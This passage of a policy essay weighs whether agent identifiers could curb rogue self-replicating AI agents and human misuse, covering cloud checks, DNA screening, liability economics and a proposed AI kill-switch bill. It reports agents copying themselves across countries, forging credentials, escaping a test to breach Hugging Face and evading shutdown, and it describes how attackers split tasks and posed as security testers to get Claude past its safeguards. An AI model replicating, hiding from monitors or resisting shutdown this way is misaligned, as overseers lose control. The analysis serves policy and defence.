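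A national rule would also not cover providers in other countries. Qu and colleagues expect agents to spread across providers and jurisdictions, and Ball imagines swarms that rent from dozens of cloud companies at once. In one of Palisade's runs, an agent left copies on machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India, crossing borders as easily as it moved between machines in one region. Shutting down all the copies would have required cooperation in four countries.

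Qu and colleagues conclude from this that central control "affects prevalence, not existence". This seems right, but it may understate how useful such control is. A few self-sustaining agents confined to expensive, unreliable hosts would be much less dangerous than a million with access to the best data centres.

Hacking is a bigger problem for this line of defence, because an agent that takes over someone else's computer doesn't have to identify itself to a supplier. Household devices have no equivalent of a cloud provider to switch the copies off, and the owner of a smart oven is unlikely to notice a copy running on it. Identifiers cannot help at this step, except perhaps by revealing copies that later try to buy something. Better security on the devices would help, and Anthropic called for it.

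Cloud checks can still help, because larger models are harder to run unnoticed. The models that Zhou and Freeman tried on household devices are far less capable than the ones that broke into Hugging Face. Large models need specialised chips, which are costly and in demand, so the chips' owners will often notice if somebody else is using them. For now, the agents capable of the greatest harm are also the most dependent on suppliers who could identify them. That may change as small models improve. A small model that spreads by itself could also steal money or passwords and use them to rent a stronger one.

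### Accounts, and staying ahead of the shutdowns

Every copy also needs ordinary accounts for things like email, freelance work and access to other models. Checks on these accounts vary widely, and Chan and colleagues note that some services can attribute activity only to a pseudonymous internet user. One actor can therefore pose as many, which is known as a Sybil attack. An agent using such accounts still risks suspension. Qu and colleagues say many of the risks facing agents today come from platforms that suspend accounts, limit usage or change their policies, and they expect this to push developers towards agents that depend on no single platform.

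A family of copies persists if new copies appear faster than existing ones are removed. Suppose each copy sets up another every ten days and lasts twelve days on average before a host shuts it down. The family then doubles about every six weeks. If identity checks prevented a third of these new copies and nothing else changed, the family would instead shrink by half about every six weeks.

So a check that fails two times in three could still be decisive. This differs from a single catastrophic act, where the attacker needs only one success. However, the calculation treats the failures as independent, and they would not be. If one copy found a lenient provider, it could tell the others, and the share of blocked attempts would drop. The calculation also assumes that copies have to rent computers. If a replicator on hijacked devices doubled every three days when left alone, defenders would have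 to clean each device within about four days on average to hold the number steady, and identifiers would not speed up the cleaning.

Identification could also raise the rate of shutdowns if finding one copy led investigators to the rest. A rogue agent has no reason to carry the labels that make this possible, but investigators might be able to trace its payments instead, because many cryptocurrencies record every payment publicly. Qu and colleagues describe some arrangements in which all copies share one wallet and others in which each copy has its own. A shared wallet lets the creator cut off every copy by withdrawing the funds. The researchers expect arrangements that pay the creator to appear first, which would give investigators payments to trace, at least in the early cases.

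| What the agent needs | Gatekeeper | Identity check in late 2026 | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights of a closed model | The developer | Internal access controls | The agent already runs inside them |
| Weights of an open-weight model | Sites that host models | Often none | Anyone can pass on a copy |
| Ordinary money | Banks | Required by law in most countries | The account holder may be a front |
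| Cryptocurrency | Exchanges, and sellers that accept it | Common at exchanges, patchy among sellers | An agent may never need an exchange |
| Rented computing | Cloud providers | Mostly a means of payment | Lenient providers and other countries |
| Hijacked computing | None | None | Only the machine's own security |
| Other accounts | Email, freelance and AI services | Varies, sometimes only a pseudonym | Fake or borrowed accounts |
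| Persistence | The same suppliers, again for each copy | As above | Copies share what works |

### Refusing whoever shows no identifier

Identifiers can help against rogue agents even when those agents carry none. If nearly all honest agents carry identifiers, the few agents without them will include most of the rogue ones, and a service can refuse, slow down or inspect that small group without affecting the rest.

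The size of this effect depends on how many honest agents take part. Suppose agents send 1,000,000 requests a day to a group of services, and 100 of those requests come from rogue agents without identifiers. If 60% of honest requests carry an identifier, about 400,000 do not, so a service would have to examine about 4,000 honest requests for each rogue one. At 99% participation, it would have to examine about 100 honest requests for each rogue one. At 99.9%, it would have to examine about ten, which a careful service could do.

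Most of the benefit therefore comes only when nearly all agents have identifiers. Going from no identifiers to 60% coverage raises the rogue share only from 0.01% to 0.025%, whereas going from 99% to 99.9% multiplies it by nine. Voluntary schemes tend to stall well short of such coverage, and so do some mandatory ones. Five years after its deadline, the American system for signing telephone calls covered just over half of them.

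A service could refuse every unidentified request today, and it would block the same 100 rogue requests at any level of participation. Higher participation only reduces the number of honest customers it turns away. A cloud provider worried enough about a catastrophe might accept turning them away long before participation reaches 99.9%, but a shop never would.

People carry no agent identifier either, so the pool also includes requests from people who have not shown that they are human. The table shows the rogue share of the pool with those requests counted.

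| Requests from unverified people | 60% of honest agents identified | 99% | 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.025% | 1.0% | 9.1% |
| 10,000 | 0.024% | 0.50% | 0.90% |
| 100,000 | 0.020% | 0.091% | 0.099% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0071% | 0.0099% | 0.010% |

If the pool includes a million requests from people, even near-perfect participation by agents barely helps, because those requests keep the rogue share at or below 0.01%. A million is a plausible assumption. Hadfield and colleagues cite a July 2026 Cloudflare report that just over half of internet traffic is not human, so people still account for nearly half, and much of the rest comes from ordinary scripts rather than AI agents.

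Getting from the bottom row to the top would require nearly all people to prove that they are human. Ball thinks a well-designed system could confirm that an account belongs to a person without revealing which person. That would reduce the loss of privacy, but a person could lend the proof to an agent, or an agent could steal it.

Chan and colleagues also discuss agent channels, where a service would give agents a separate entrance. The pool at that entrance would contain no people, so the first row of the table would apply to it. But a rogue agent would use the entrance for people unless the service could detect it there.

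Some services already require customers to identify themselves. Banks do so before opening an account, and Ball wants the same for large-scale computing and orders of synthetic DNA. These services lose very little by refusing unidentified customers, because their ordinary customers have all identified themselves. But most of the protection comes from checking the customer. An agent identifier adds only that an agent is acting on the account, which agent it is, and perhaps what it is allowed to do. The bank gets none of this information if an undeclared agent logs in with the customer's own password.

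The calculation also assumes that rogue agents stay unidentified. The stricter services become, the more an agent gains from a borrowed or stolen identifier, and agents forged credentials inside OpenAI in July 2026 when doing so helped them. Suppose 50 of the 100 rogue requests come with somebody else's valid identifier. At 99.9% participation, about 5% of unidentified requests are still rogue, so inspecting them remains worthwhile. The other 50 rogue requests are hidden among almost a million identified ones, about one in 20,000, which services have been told to check less strictly.

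Some proposals, such as Ball's for ownerless agents, would let a rogue agent have a genuine identifier of its own, which would pass every check until the agent did something wrong.

Qu and colleagues also suggest watching for unusual patterns in how automated customers acquire computing power, which requires no identifier. A provider could notice that a week-old account is renting servers, loading the same large file on each and using each to open further accounts. The provider could see this pattern whether or not the customer claimed to be a person or had a valid identifier. Such monitoring would raise false alarms, because honest companies also start many identical servers at once, and identifiers could help a provider clear those customers quickly.

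### One identifier, many copies

A passport works because its holder is one person, who cannot be in two places at once or become someone else to escape a bad record. AI agents can copy themselves, divide and change, and most ways of attaching an identifier work poorly for at least one of these.

Tying identities to hardware is one way to stop agents from gaining new ones by copying themselves. Drake (2026) proposes this in *Agent Identity Registry System*, a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops the internet's technical standards. Many computers contain a security chip with a unique secret key, installed by the manufacturer, that nobody can extract or clone. In Drake's design, each such device can support at most one identity, so a thousand fake agents would require a thousand devices. Identities and their reputations are permanent. Agents without suitable hardware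 can still register, but only in the lowest of five tiers of trust. Drake's own organisation, 1id.com, enrols agents, so Drake has an interest in the proposal's adoption. The draft had no official standing as a standard and was due to expire in October 2026.

The design would work well for a delivery robot, which has one body, but a software agent that moves to another server cannot take the key with it. Drake would let it add the new machine to its old identity, but an agent with a bad record could instead abandon the old machine and register on the new one under a new identity. Because the registry in effect tracks computers rather than agents, the bad record stays with the old chip, where a different agent could inherit it.

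Many agents run in data centres on virtual machines, where the chip is software. Drake acknowledges that whoever controls the underlying system can create as many such chips as they like. And the scarcity of devices protects the scheme only against attackers who have to buy them, since an agent that spreads by taking over other people's computers gains a device with each one.

The alternative is a secret key stored as data, which an agent and all its copies can take wherever they go. If an agent with a good record made a thousand copies, all of them could use that record, and if one committed a crime, blacklisting the key would block all the others too. That might be fair if the copies were all part of one criminal operation, but not if they had separated months earlier and were working for different people. The registry could not simply reject keys used in many places, because a business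 running a hundred copies of its booking agent would look much the same.

The genealogy that Hadfield and colleagues ask for is meant to solve this problem, but somebody has to record each copy at the time. A cloud company that starts the copy for a customer can do so reliably. An agent that copies its own weights to a rented or hijacked machine would have to report its own copying, so the genealogy would be missing the copies that investigators most need to trace.

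Over time it also becomes less clear what the label refers to. Qu and colleagues describe agents that rewrite their strategies and internal parameters, and whose offspring drift from the original design. After a few months, a certificate an auditor issued for the first version may no longer be accurate for any of its descendants. Qu and colleagues suggest attaching legal obligations to an agent's assets, for instance through powers to freeze or seize its funds, while also holding liable anyone who materially helped launch it. A court can establish how much money is in an account even if there is no right answer about which of several hundred diverging copies is the registered agent.

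## Whether identification would expose people who direct agents to cause mass harm

People already direct agents to attack others. Most known cases involve espionage, theft or extortion rather than mass casualties, but they are useful evidence because someone planning a far worse attack could hide in the same ways.

The usefulness of identification depends mainly on where the attacker gets a model. Some attackers use an AI company's model through their own accounts and take little care to hide. More skilled attackers use stolen or false identities, and others run a model themselves.

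### The espionage campaign of 2025

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected a group using its programming agent, Claude Code, to break into computers. The group, which Anthropic calls GTG-1002, targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. A handful of the break-ins succeeded, according to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025).

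People chose the targets. The group's software then divided each attack into small technical tasks and gave them to separate instances of Claude, so that each task looked legitimate on its own. The operators told Claude that they worked for real security firms and were testing defences. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the work. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding a weakness and writing code to exploit it, and a person then spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the next step.

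The deception worked until the sustained activity triggered detection. At its peak the group made thousands of requests, at several operations per second, a rate no human team could match by hand. Anthropic spent ten days working out the extent of the operation. It banned accounts as it found them, told affected organisations and worked with the authorities.

A victim could at best find traces of one break-in, while Anthropic could see the attacks on all the targets and how Claude had sorted the stolen data by its value as intelligence. When Anthropic announced the case, it attributed the campaign with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group, but it published no evidence for the attribution and named no agency or person. In September 2026 it referred to the same campaign as the work of a "suspected" state-sponsored group. So even the company that hosted the agents, with its own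 records to search, publicly named only a country and a type of sponsor.

An identifier would probably never have reached the victims. Claude ran on Anthropic's servers but acted through tools the group controlled, including dedicated machines for running commands. Anthropic could not have labeled traffic from those machines. The group's software would have had to pass any identifier on, and the group had a strong reason to remove it.

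If a label had somehow got through, a victim that noticed the break-in could have called Anthropic, which could then have warned the other targets. This might have saved time, though it is unclear how long the campaign had been running before Anthropic noticed it. The label would not have revealed who was behind the campaign, because it would only have led to accounts Anthropic could already examine.

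Checking who was behind each account might have shortened the ten days if one person had opened several accounts. A state agency could get around such checks by using a different person for each account.

### Careless attackers on hosted models

Some attackers are much easier to identify. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes Chinese-speaking operators, probably based in Changsha, who targeted roughly 50 organisations. Anthropic identified two of them as undergraduates at a university in Hunan province. One was interviewing for a job in offensive hacking at a Chinese security company. In another case, a French-speaking member of a data-theft ring exposed the address of his server and several of his passwords and tokens.

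A company that hosts a model can catch people who direct agents to cause mass harm without agent identifiers, because it has their accounts and often their conversations. Between March 2025 and March 2026, Anthropic banned 832 accounts for cyber misuse after finding them through automated safeguards and its own investigators. A host can also see an attack while the attacker is still preparing it, before there is a victim who could check an identifier.

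Outsiders can still help by sending tips to AI companies. After a tip from researchers who study the Wagner mercenary group, Anthropic discovered a Russian propaganda operation that worked through a radio station in the Central African Republic. Those researchers already knew what they were looking for, but a public identifier would let an ordinary victim send a similar tip to the right company. As in the telephone scam, the identifier would mainly save investigators time.

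Much of the worry about AI and biological weapons concerns people without expertise, who would need the most help from a model and would probably make the most mistakes when trying to hide. Anthropic thinks that users who openly state malicious intent are often unsophisticated. Account checks and monitoring may therefore work best against the people whom AI would help most, as long as the best models are available only from companies that use both.

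### Attackers who use someone else's name

A skilled attacker can make the records point to an innocent person. According to Anthropic, a criminal can sell a stolen API key, use it to run computations at the owner's expense, or hide behind it, because the activity appears to come from the owner. A French-speaking activist who attacked European political parties and media ran a month-long campaign on stolen keys, rotating among them so that his requests blended in with the owners'. He targeted 42 organisations and got into at least 14. Members of the data-theft ring used one company's key for about three weeks to attack others.

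The supply of such credentials is growing. Google's threat researchers watched a suspected attacker use AI to plan, build and launch a mass credential-theft campaign in under six hours, according to Biometric Update's *Agents are going rogue*. Attackers also look for models left open to the internet. Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (2026) describes a decoy of this kind set up by researchers at the security company Symantec. An attacker's program instructed the decoy to work for up to 100,000 steps without asking a human, finding new targets, stealing databases and installing cryptocurrency miners. The decoy received more than 127,000 outside requests during the monitoring period, most of them from people or programs probing for models or trying stolen keys.

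If Anthropic had issued an identifier to every instance, the activist's agents would have received genuine ones in the names of the companies he had robbed. Victims would have complained to those companies, which would then have replaced their keys. That might have ended the campaign sooner, but it would not have exposed him, and suspicion might have fallen on the companies.

Identifiers might still help the owner of a stolen key. If a company could see a list of every agent running in its name, as a cardholder sees a list of purchases, it might spot the strange ones within a day. The AI company would only have to show customers its own records. This would work best if the attacker's agents did something unusual, and less well if the customer ran thousands of agents of its own.

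Stricter identity checks would make false accounts more expensive, but criminals already have ways around such checks. One Russian-speaking criminal sent people to a fake verification page that passed their details on to a real know-your-customer check, then took over the session once the victims had been verified.

People can also hide behind resellers. In May 2026 Anthropic blocked a request for help with a grant application for research to make the chikungunya virus more transmissible and better at evading the immune system. The request came through a platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic does not offer its models. The platform sent its traffic through the United States and used a service that kept no record of the content. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator returned within days and within weeks was using subscriptions registered to new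 identities.

An identifier on the platform's agents would have led to the platform, or to whichever false identity it was using at the time. Only the platform knew which scientist had asked for what. Identifying people behind resellers would therefore require resellers to check their customers and pass the information on, and these resellers were in business to avoid doing that. Anthropic concludes that safe access to advanced biological abilities will require both evidence of who the users are and some retained data. That seems right, because a verified name is of little use to an investigator if nobody recorded what that person did.

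### Attackers who run their own models

When an attacker downloads an open-weight model and runs it on his own computers, no AI company has an account to check or conversations to read. Two cases from 2026 suggest what investigators can find without those records.

In July, Unit 42, the security research team at Palo Alto Networks, published an analysis of a Chinese-speaking hacker who had given an agent brief instructions over Telegram. The agent used a model from DeepSeek, which publishes its weights. It chose targets, downloaded attack code and tried but failed to break in. The hacker also attacked more than 460 systems by hand and succeeded three times. Help Net Security's *Chinese hacker used DeepSeek to launch autonomous cyberattacks on vulnerable servers* (2026) reports that researchers discovered the operation because the agent misconfigured a file server and exposed the hacker's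 whole set of tools. The researchers learned two of his aliases.

In November, Malbear Labs described how an agent running on another DeepSeek model had spent more than two weeks attacking a European telecommunications company and 13 organisations that used its data centres. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Jailbroken AI Agent Ran Two-Week Attack on European Telecom*, Malbear found the attacker's files in an unprotected folder during a routine search. It thought the operator was probably of Chinese origin but could not link him to a government.

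It is unclear whether either attacker ran the model himself or paid to use it over the internet. If he paid, some company had an account for him, though that company might not help a foreign investigator. There is a clearer case of self-hosting, in which a Chinese military researcher built software for choosing which air defences to attack, with Taiwanese targets as the default. He used Claude, but Anthropic noticed that he had also connected the software to a model on an internal network. Anthropic could ban his account but could do nothing about the other model.

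An agent identifier is almost no help against people who run their own models and want to hide. The hacker could have left it out or made one up. The work might have been harder if a service the agent relied on, such as the search engine it used to find vulnerable computers, had required an identifier. But attackers can usually get such services under a false name, just as they can get a model.

Both hackers were discovered because they made careless mistakes. The known cases are probably misleading, because people who run their own models and avoid such mistakes rarely appear in published reports. These two cases therefore don't show that investigators can usually manage without account records.

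Restricting open-weight models would bring more attackers back to companies that keep records, but it would also hurt defenders. When Hugging Face investigated the July attack by OpenAI's agents, the leading American models refused to help because their safeguards could not tell an investigator from an attacker. Its staff instead used a Chinese open-weight model on their own computers, according to Help Net Security's *Hugging Face breach reignites open-weights debate, raises liability questions* (2026). Nvidia and others took this as a reason to avoid early restrictions. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied that open access might sometimes help attackers more than defenders, and that rigorous testing before release should decide whether it does.

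### Reserving the strongest abilities for people who prove who they are

An AI company can help defenders without helping everyone by reserving its models' most dangerous abilities for people who have proved who they are. OpenAI does this through Trusted Access for Cyber, and Anthropic through Project Glasswing. Both programmes combine identity checks with monitoring and the power to withdraw access, according to Biometric Update. Such a scheme might have got Hugging Face's investigators past the refusals.

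Evidence that such programmes keep attackers out is encouraging but limited. Between December 2025 and August 2026, Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on Mythos, its restricted class of models, or on Fable, its most capable generally available model. The only misuse it found on either was an attempt at illicit distillation, which means training a rival model on another model's answers without permission. One criminal tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased Claude model, and all failed.

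Anyone in a supported country could use Fable, so identity checks cannot explain its record. Its safeguards against cyber misuse are a better explanation. Anthropic reports that these safeguards led researchers at the Chinese company Zhipu to give up trying to copy Fable's cyber abilities. The models had also been available for only a few months, and Anthropic could count only the misuse it detected. Some criminals have started targeting the vetted outsiders, such as AI vendors and evaluators, so one careless member can make a whole programme less secure.

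Identity is useful in biology because the content of a request often doesn't show whether it is dangerous. Anthropic gives five examples of scientists whose work could have served medicine or weapons, and does not claim that any of them intended harm. In the chikungunya case, the company became more concerned when it learned that the work would take place at a military research institute. Susan Monarez, a microbiologist who reviewed the findings before publication, told The New York Times in *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* that they supported concerns about bad actors covertly using advanced AI. The important fact was the scientist's employer, which a label for the agent would have included only if somebody had checked and recorded it.

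Identity-checked access also depends on collecting the right information about users in advance. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to block foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after concern about a reported way around the models' safeguards. The order covered foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees, according to CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order*. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality in real time, as eWeek's *US Directive Forces Anthropic to Disable Fable 5 Worldwide* explains, so it disabled both models for everyone. The models stayed off for 18 days.

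The shutdown also affected Mythos 5, although Anthropic offered it only to selected partners. Vetting an organisation evidently does not establish the nationality of everyone who uses its account. Agent identifiers would have helped only if they had included the nationality of the person behind each agent, which few proposals call for. Adding nationality would make the identifiers much more intrusive, and it would be a crude way to find dangerous people, since most foreigners are harmless and some attackers are American.

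The episode does show that better identity checks can limit the harm done by a restriction. If Anthropic had known its users' nationalities, its American customers could have kept working. But this benefit to ordinary users has little to do with exposing anyone who meant to cause mass harm.

### Checking identity only for dangerous orders

A narrower idea is to check identity only when someone tries to do something dangerous. Ball wants such checks on orders for biological materials, as do Hadfield and colleagues. These checks work whichever model the attacker uses, because even someone who runs a model at home needs physical materials to make a weapon, and a supplier can ask who they are.

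Firms that make DNA to order can compare the requested sequence with those of known pathogens and toxins, and check whether the customer has a legitimate reason to want it. Many large firms do both voluntarily under the rules of an industry body, the International Gene Synthesis Consortium. In 2024 the US government issued a framework under which federally funded researchers would buy only from firms that screen, but in May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it.

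Such checks have been easy to get around. In a test published in 2024, researchers at MIT ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers, and 36 shipped them. A customer can also divide a sequence among several firms, buy from a firm that does not screen, or make short pieces on a benchtop machine.

Anthropic's biology cases suggest two other gaps. One researcher planned work on bird flu viruses adapted to mammals, and his data suggested his group already had samples of the virus, so he might have needed to order very little. Two other researchers used AI to redesign toxins or generate new ones, and the results may not appear on a list of known sequences.

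Suppose a university laboratory uses an agent to order supplies, and an attacker tricks the agent into ordering part of a toxin gene. The firm selling the DNA sees an order from a real laboratory with a good record. An agent identifier could reveal that the agent has permission to order only routine supplies, so the firm would call the laboratory. But even without an identifier, the parcel would go to the laboratory, where the attacker could not collect it without an accomplice. If he changed the address, the firm could notice without knowing anything about the agent. DNA sellers ship to a physical address, so they have a check that most online services lack.

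The table sets out a judgement of how much each kind of check would help.

| Way round the screening | Better checks on the human customer | What an agent identifier would add |
|---|---|---|
| Buying from a firm that does not screen | No help unless the law makes every firm check | Nothing |
| Dividing a sequence among several firms | Useful if the firms compare customers | Another way to link the orders, if one agent placed them all |
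| Disguising a sequence or designing a new toxin | Some help, since an unsuitable customer may still stand out | Nothing |
| Ordering as a scientist at a real institution | Useful only if the firm asks about the purpose and the employer | Perhaps who approved the order |
| Tricking or hijacking a laboratory's agent | Useful, through a call to the laboratory | Evidence that the agent lacked permission |
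| Making DNA on a benchtop machine | Only when someone buys the machine or its chemicals | Nothing |
| Using a virus already in the laboratory | No help | Nothing |

Linking orders across firms is probably the most valuable of these additions, because no single firm can see the whole sequence. Under the workshop's pairwise codes, only the registry could link orders, and only if firms reported them. A careful attacker would also use a new agent for each firm. Comparing customers and delivery addresses would catch more of these attempts, including those by people who order by hand.

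Requiring every supplier to check both the customer and the sequence would do more than adding an agent identifier to the voluntary checks.

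## Whether tracing after the event is worth anything when the harm is catastrophic

Tracing begins only after something has gone wrong, whereas a DNA supplier that checks its customers may prevent an attack. If an agent has killed ten thousand people, identifying the company that ran it cannot lead to adequate compensation, because no payment could make up for the loss. But the prospect of being traced might make people more careful beforehand, and knowing who runs an agent might help someone stop it if it is still doing harm.

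### The price of getting caught

Economists usually treat deterrence as a calculation. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, assumes that a person commits an offence when he expects to gain more from it than from using his time and money in some other way. The deterrent is roughly the chance of getting caught multiplied by the penalty. To someone indifferent to risk, a one-in-ten chance of a $1 million fine is as bad as a guaranteed fine of $100,000.

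Penalties should therefore be larger when offenders are harder to catch. Friedman (1981) quotes the legal scholar Richard Posner's rule that the penalty should equal the social cost of the act divided by the chance that the offender has to pay. If an agent causes $1 million of damage and investigators trace one such agent in four, the owner of a traced agent should pay $4 million.

Identifiers would raise the chance of getting caught, which seems to deter people more than the severity of the penalty. In *Deterrence*, the criminologist Nagin draws this conclusion from reviews of the evidence. The US National Institute of Justice's *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016) endorses it, largely based on his work. This research is about ordinary crime, so it is weaker evidence about AI companies and almost no evidence about agents acting for themselves.

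### When the harm is larger than the company

Even a company that is certain to get caught may have too little reason to be careful. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) examines people and firms whose assets are smaller than the harm they might cause. A court cannot take more than they have, so they treat any larger liability as if it were equal to their assets. One example is an electric utility with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses.

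Suppose an AI company with $1 billion in assets runs agents that have a 1% chance of causing $10 billion of harm. The company could lose at most a tenth of that. A better containment system would halve the risk and cost $8 million.

| Who bears the loss | Expected loss without the system | Expected loss with it | Benefit of the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone affected | $100 million | $50 million | $50 million |
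| The company, if investigators always trace it | $10 million | $5 million | $5 million |
| The company, if they trace it half the time | $5 million | $2.5 million | $2.5 million |

The system is worth more to society than it costs, but the company loses money by buying it. Perfect tracing doubles the company's incentive to buy the system, but the company would still lose $3 million.

Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan (2005), in *Disappearing Defendants v. Judgment Proof Injurers*, separate two ways an injurer can escape liability. His expected liability falls in proportion to how often victims fail to bring him to court, and his liability is capped at what he can pay. Identifiers plausibly help only when the injurer is hard to find. This supports limiting them to ordinary misuse, because a company can usually afford to repay a $10,000 fraud and the main difficulty is finding the company.

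The problem also depends on the legal rule. The example so far has assumed strict liability, under which the company pays for any harm it causes. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if it failed to take reasonable care, and Shavell found that this gives a stronger incentive to take care. If a court would consider the containment system reasonable care, the company faces an expected loss of $10 million without the system and none with it, so it would pay the $8 million for the system.

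Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan add that a negligent injurer can escape liability by showing that the accident would have happened anyway, as half of the disasters in this example would have. If the company could prove which ones, its expected liability would fall to $5 million, and it would again do without the system.

Shavell considered several remedies, none of them perfect. One is to require liability insurance, so that the company pays a premium based on all the harm it might cause. This works well if the insurer can see how careful the company is. If it can't, a fully insured company may take less care than an uninsured one. Agent identifiers might help somewhat, since an insurer could look up the incidents linked to a company's agents before setting the premium, but the insurer would still have to be able to pay out $10 billion.

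The law could also require companies to hold a minimum level of assets, or make parent companies pay for harm their subsidiaries cause. It could threaten executives with prison, which may deter them even when their company has no assets left to lose. Shavell's other remedy, direct safety regulation, needs no tracing because an inspector can check a containment system before it fails.

The leading AI developers are worth far more than $1 billion, so the cap matters less to them. A developer with $100 billion in assets would face the whole $10 billion loss and gain $50 million from the containment system. This argument follows from Shavell's model, and Shavell (2005) expects many conclusions about individuals to apply to firms, but the argument does not work for harms in the trillions. It is also conjecture that fear of liability makes AI developers more careful in practice. OpenAI had a great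 deal to lose in June 2026, but it let a test continue for a week after its own monitoring raised an alert.

American developers do not need a licence, although advocates sometimes add that a developer could lose one. The FRONTIER Act, a bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would create something similar to the loss of a licence. It would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development in the face of an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

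### Agents with no one to punish

An agent with no principal is a much harder case, because a court can recover only what the agent owns. If it holds $5,000 and causes $10 billion of harm, a court could recover at most one two-millionth of the loss. Nobody can send it to prison. Freezing its money might not deter it either, if other copies were pursuing the same objective with their own money.

Becker's theory is about people who weigh their options. A capable agent might do that too, but it might not care about losing the things that people care about losing.

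The threat of being traced could still deter a person from releasing the agent, or push a developer to keep it from escaping. It would have to work before the release or escape, because afterwards, punishing whoever was responsible does not make the agent any less dangerous.

### Stopping every copy of a model

Apart from any deterrent effect, tracing can help people stop an agent. If investigators trace a serious failure to a model, the company that hosts it can turn off every copy, since one copy's failure is some evidence about the others. Unlike the family-wide penalties that Ball considers, this shutdown is meant to prevent another accident, whatever the copies deserve.

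There is good evidence that a government can cut off access to hosted models. In June 2026, Anthropic disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for customers worldwide on the US government's orders. Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department used export controls to do this. The government didn't need agent identifiers, because it already knew which models it was worried about and who ran them.

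Representative Ted Lieu, a Democrat, thought that export law was an awkward tool for the purpose. On 23 July he and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced a bill to give the government more direct power. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would let the secretary of homeland security order a company to slow, restrict or shut down an AI system. The secretary would act through the federal cybersecurity agency and would first have to consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence.

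The bill covers systems that took more than $100 million of computing to develop. The company must also offer the system to others and have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. The secretary could issue an order after deciding that one of these had happened outside structured testing:

- the system interfered with a lawful instruction to shut it down
- it did something unintended that killed at least ten people or caused at least $100 million in damage
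- it hid its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- it escaped control, for example by gaining unauthorised access to its own weights.

A company could ask the secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, but it would have to obey in the meantime. Defying an order could cost up to $20 million a day, and other violations up to $2 million a day. After 25 days at the higher rate, a company that only just met the revenue test would owe a year's revenue from the system.

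Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that the company would carry out a shutdown order and that officials would have no direct access to its servers. The secretary would therefore need to know which company to call. After the attack on Hugging Face, there was no identified company to call for nine days, and an identifier might have shortened that delay.

Identifiers could also make an order less drastic. The bill would require companies to be able to suspend a single account, user or pattern of use. If investigators could identify one customer's agents as the cause of the trouble, the company would not have to cut off everybody else. Hospitals or power companies might by then depend on the same model, and the bill tells the secretary to consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure.

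It is less clear that the bill would have applied to the July attack, although Lieu's office presents it as a response. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic* (2026) points out that the attack began inside a structured test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released. OpenAI could also have argued that an unreleased model earned no revenue. The bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, so the government might have answered that the agents had left the test by the time they reached Hugging Face.

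By 26 November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended in early January; otherwise he would have to introduce it again. His party had won both chambers in the midterm elections, but Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, found that the direction of AI policy in the new Congress was still unclear. The bill would also need President Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto, and in September he had called the idea that AI would destroy the world a "hoax".

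### When no company holds the switch

An order to a company does little against an open-weight model that people have already downloaded, or against an agent that has spread its weights over many machines.

The bill covers the step before this happens, because it counts a system that gets unauthorised access to its own weights as out of control. A company would have 15 days to report that, but the agent might need only a few hours to copy itself elsewhere, so the company would have to act long before the deadline.

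In November 2026 Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, proposed giving the state its own power to shut down dangerous models. The Emirati newspaper Al Bayan's *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات* reports that companies would have to prepare containment plans with cloud providers. Independent testers would check that models could not resist a shutdown or copy themselves to other servers. But according to the state's report, it is difficult to disable models already running on independent servers elsewhere.

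For such an agent, investigators need to find the machines it runs on rather than its developer. Tracing the agent to its model might help a little, because cloud companies could search for files that match its weights. That search would miss computers outside the clouds, and an agent that had altered its weights would be harder to find. Even after finding a copy, investigators would need the machine's owner, who may be in another country, to agree to turn it off.

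### Learning from small incidents

Tracing might also prevent a catastrophe by revealing a fault while it is still causing minor trouble. Suppose a model sometimes creates a hidden account when it expects someone to switch it off, and forty companies each find one strange account, delete it and think no more about it. If their logs recorded which model created the account, and someone collected the reports, the pattern would be obvious.

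Rep. Ted Lieu's office similarly argues in *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) that incident reports and preserved records would let people learn from failures, but it offers no evidence that they would. Moran had already introduced a separate bill on incident reporting in June, according to Politico's *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026).

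OpenAI had smaller warnings before the break-in at Hugging Face, and its staff traced some of them to a particular test but let the test continue. The case shows that there can be early warnings, but not that tracing them prevents harm.

The Kill Switch Act would also miss some useful warnings because it does not count incidents in structured testing, where developers discover many faults. Outside tests, its definition of lost control is so broad that it might include a coding agent cheating on a customer's task, and trivial reports could make the important ones harder to find. The bill also exempts the nonpublic information in companies' reports from freedom of information laws, so other developers might not learn about an incident unless the government told them.

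Small failures give early warning of large ones only if both have the same cause, and an agent that deliberately avoided small failures while waiting to cause a large one would give no warning.

### Attacks that no government ordered

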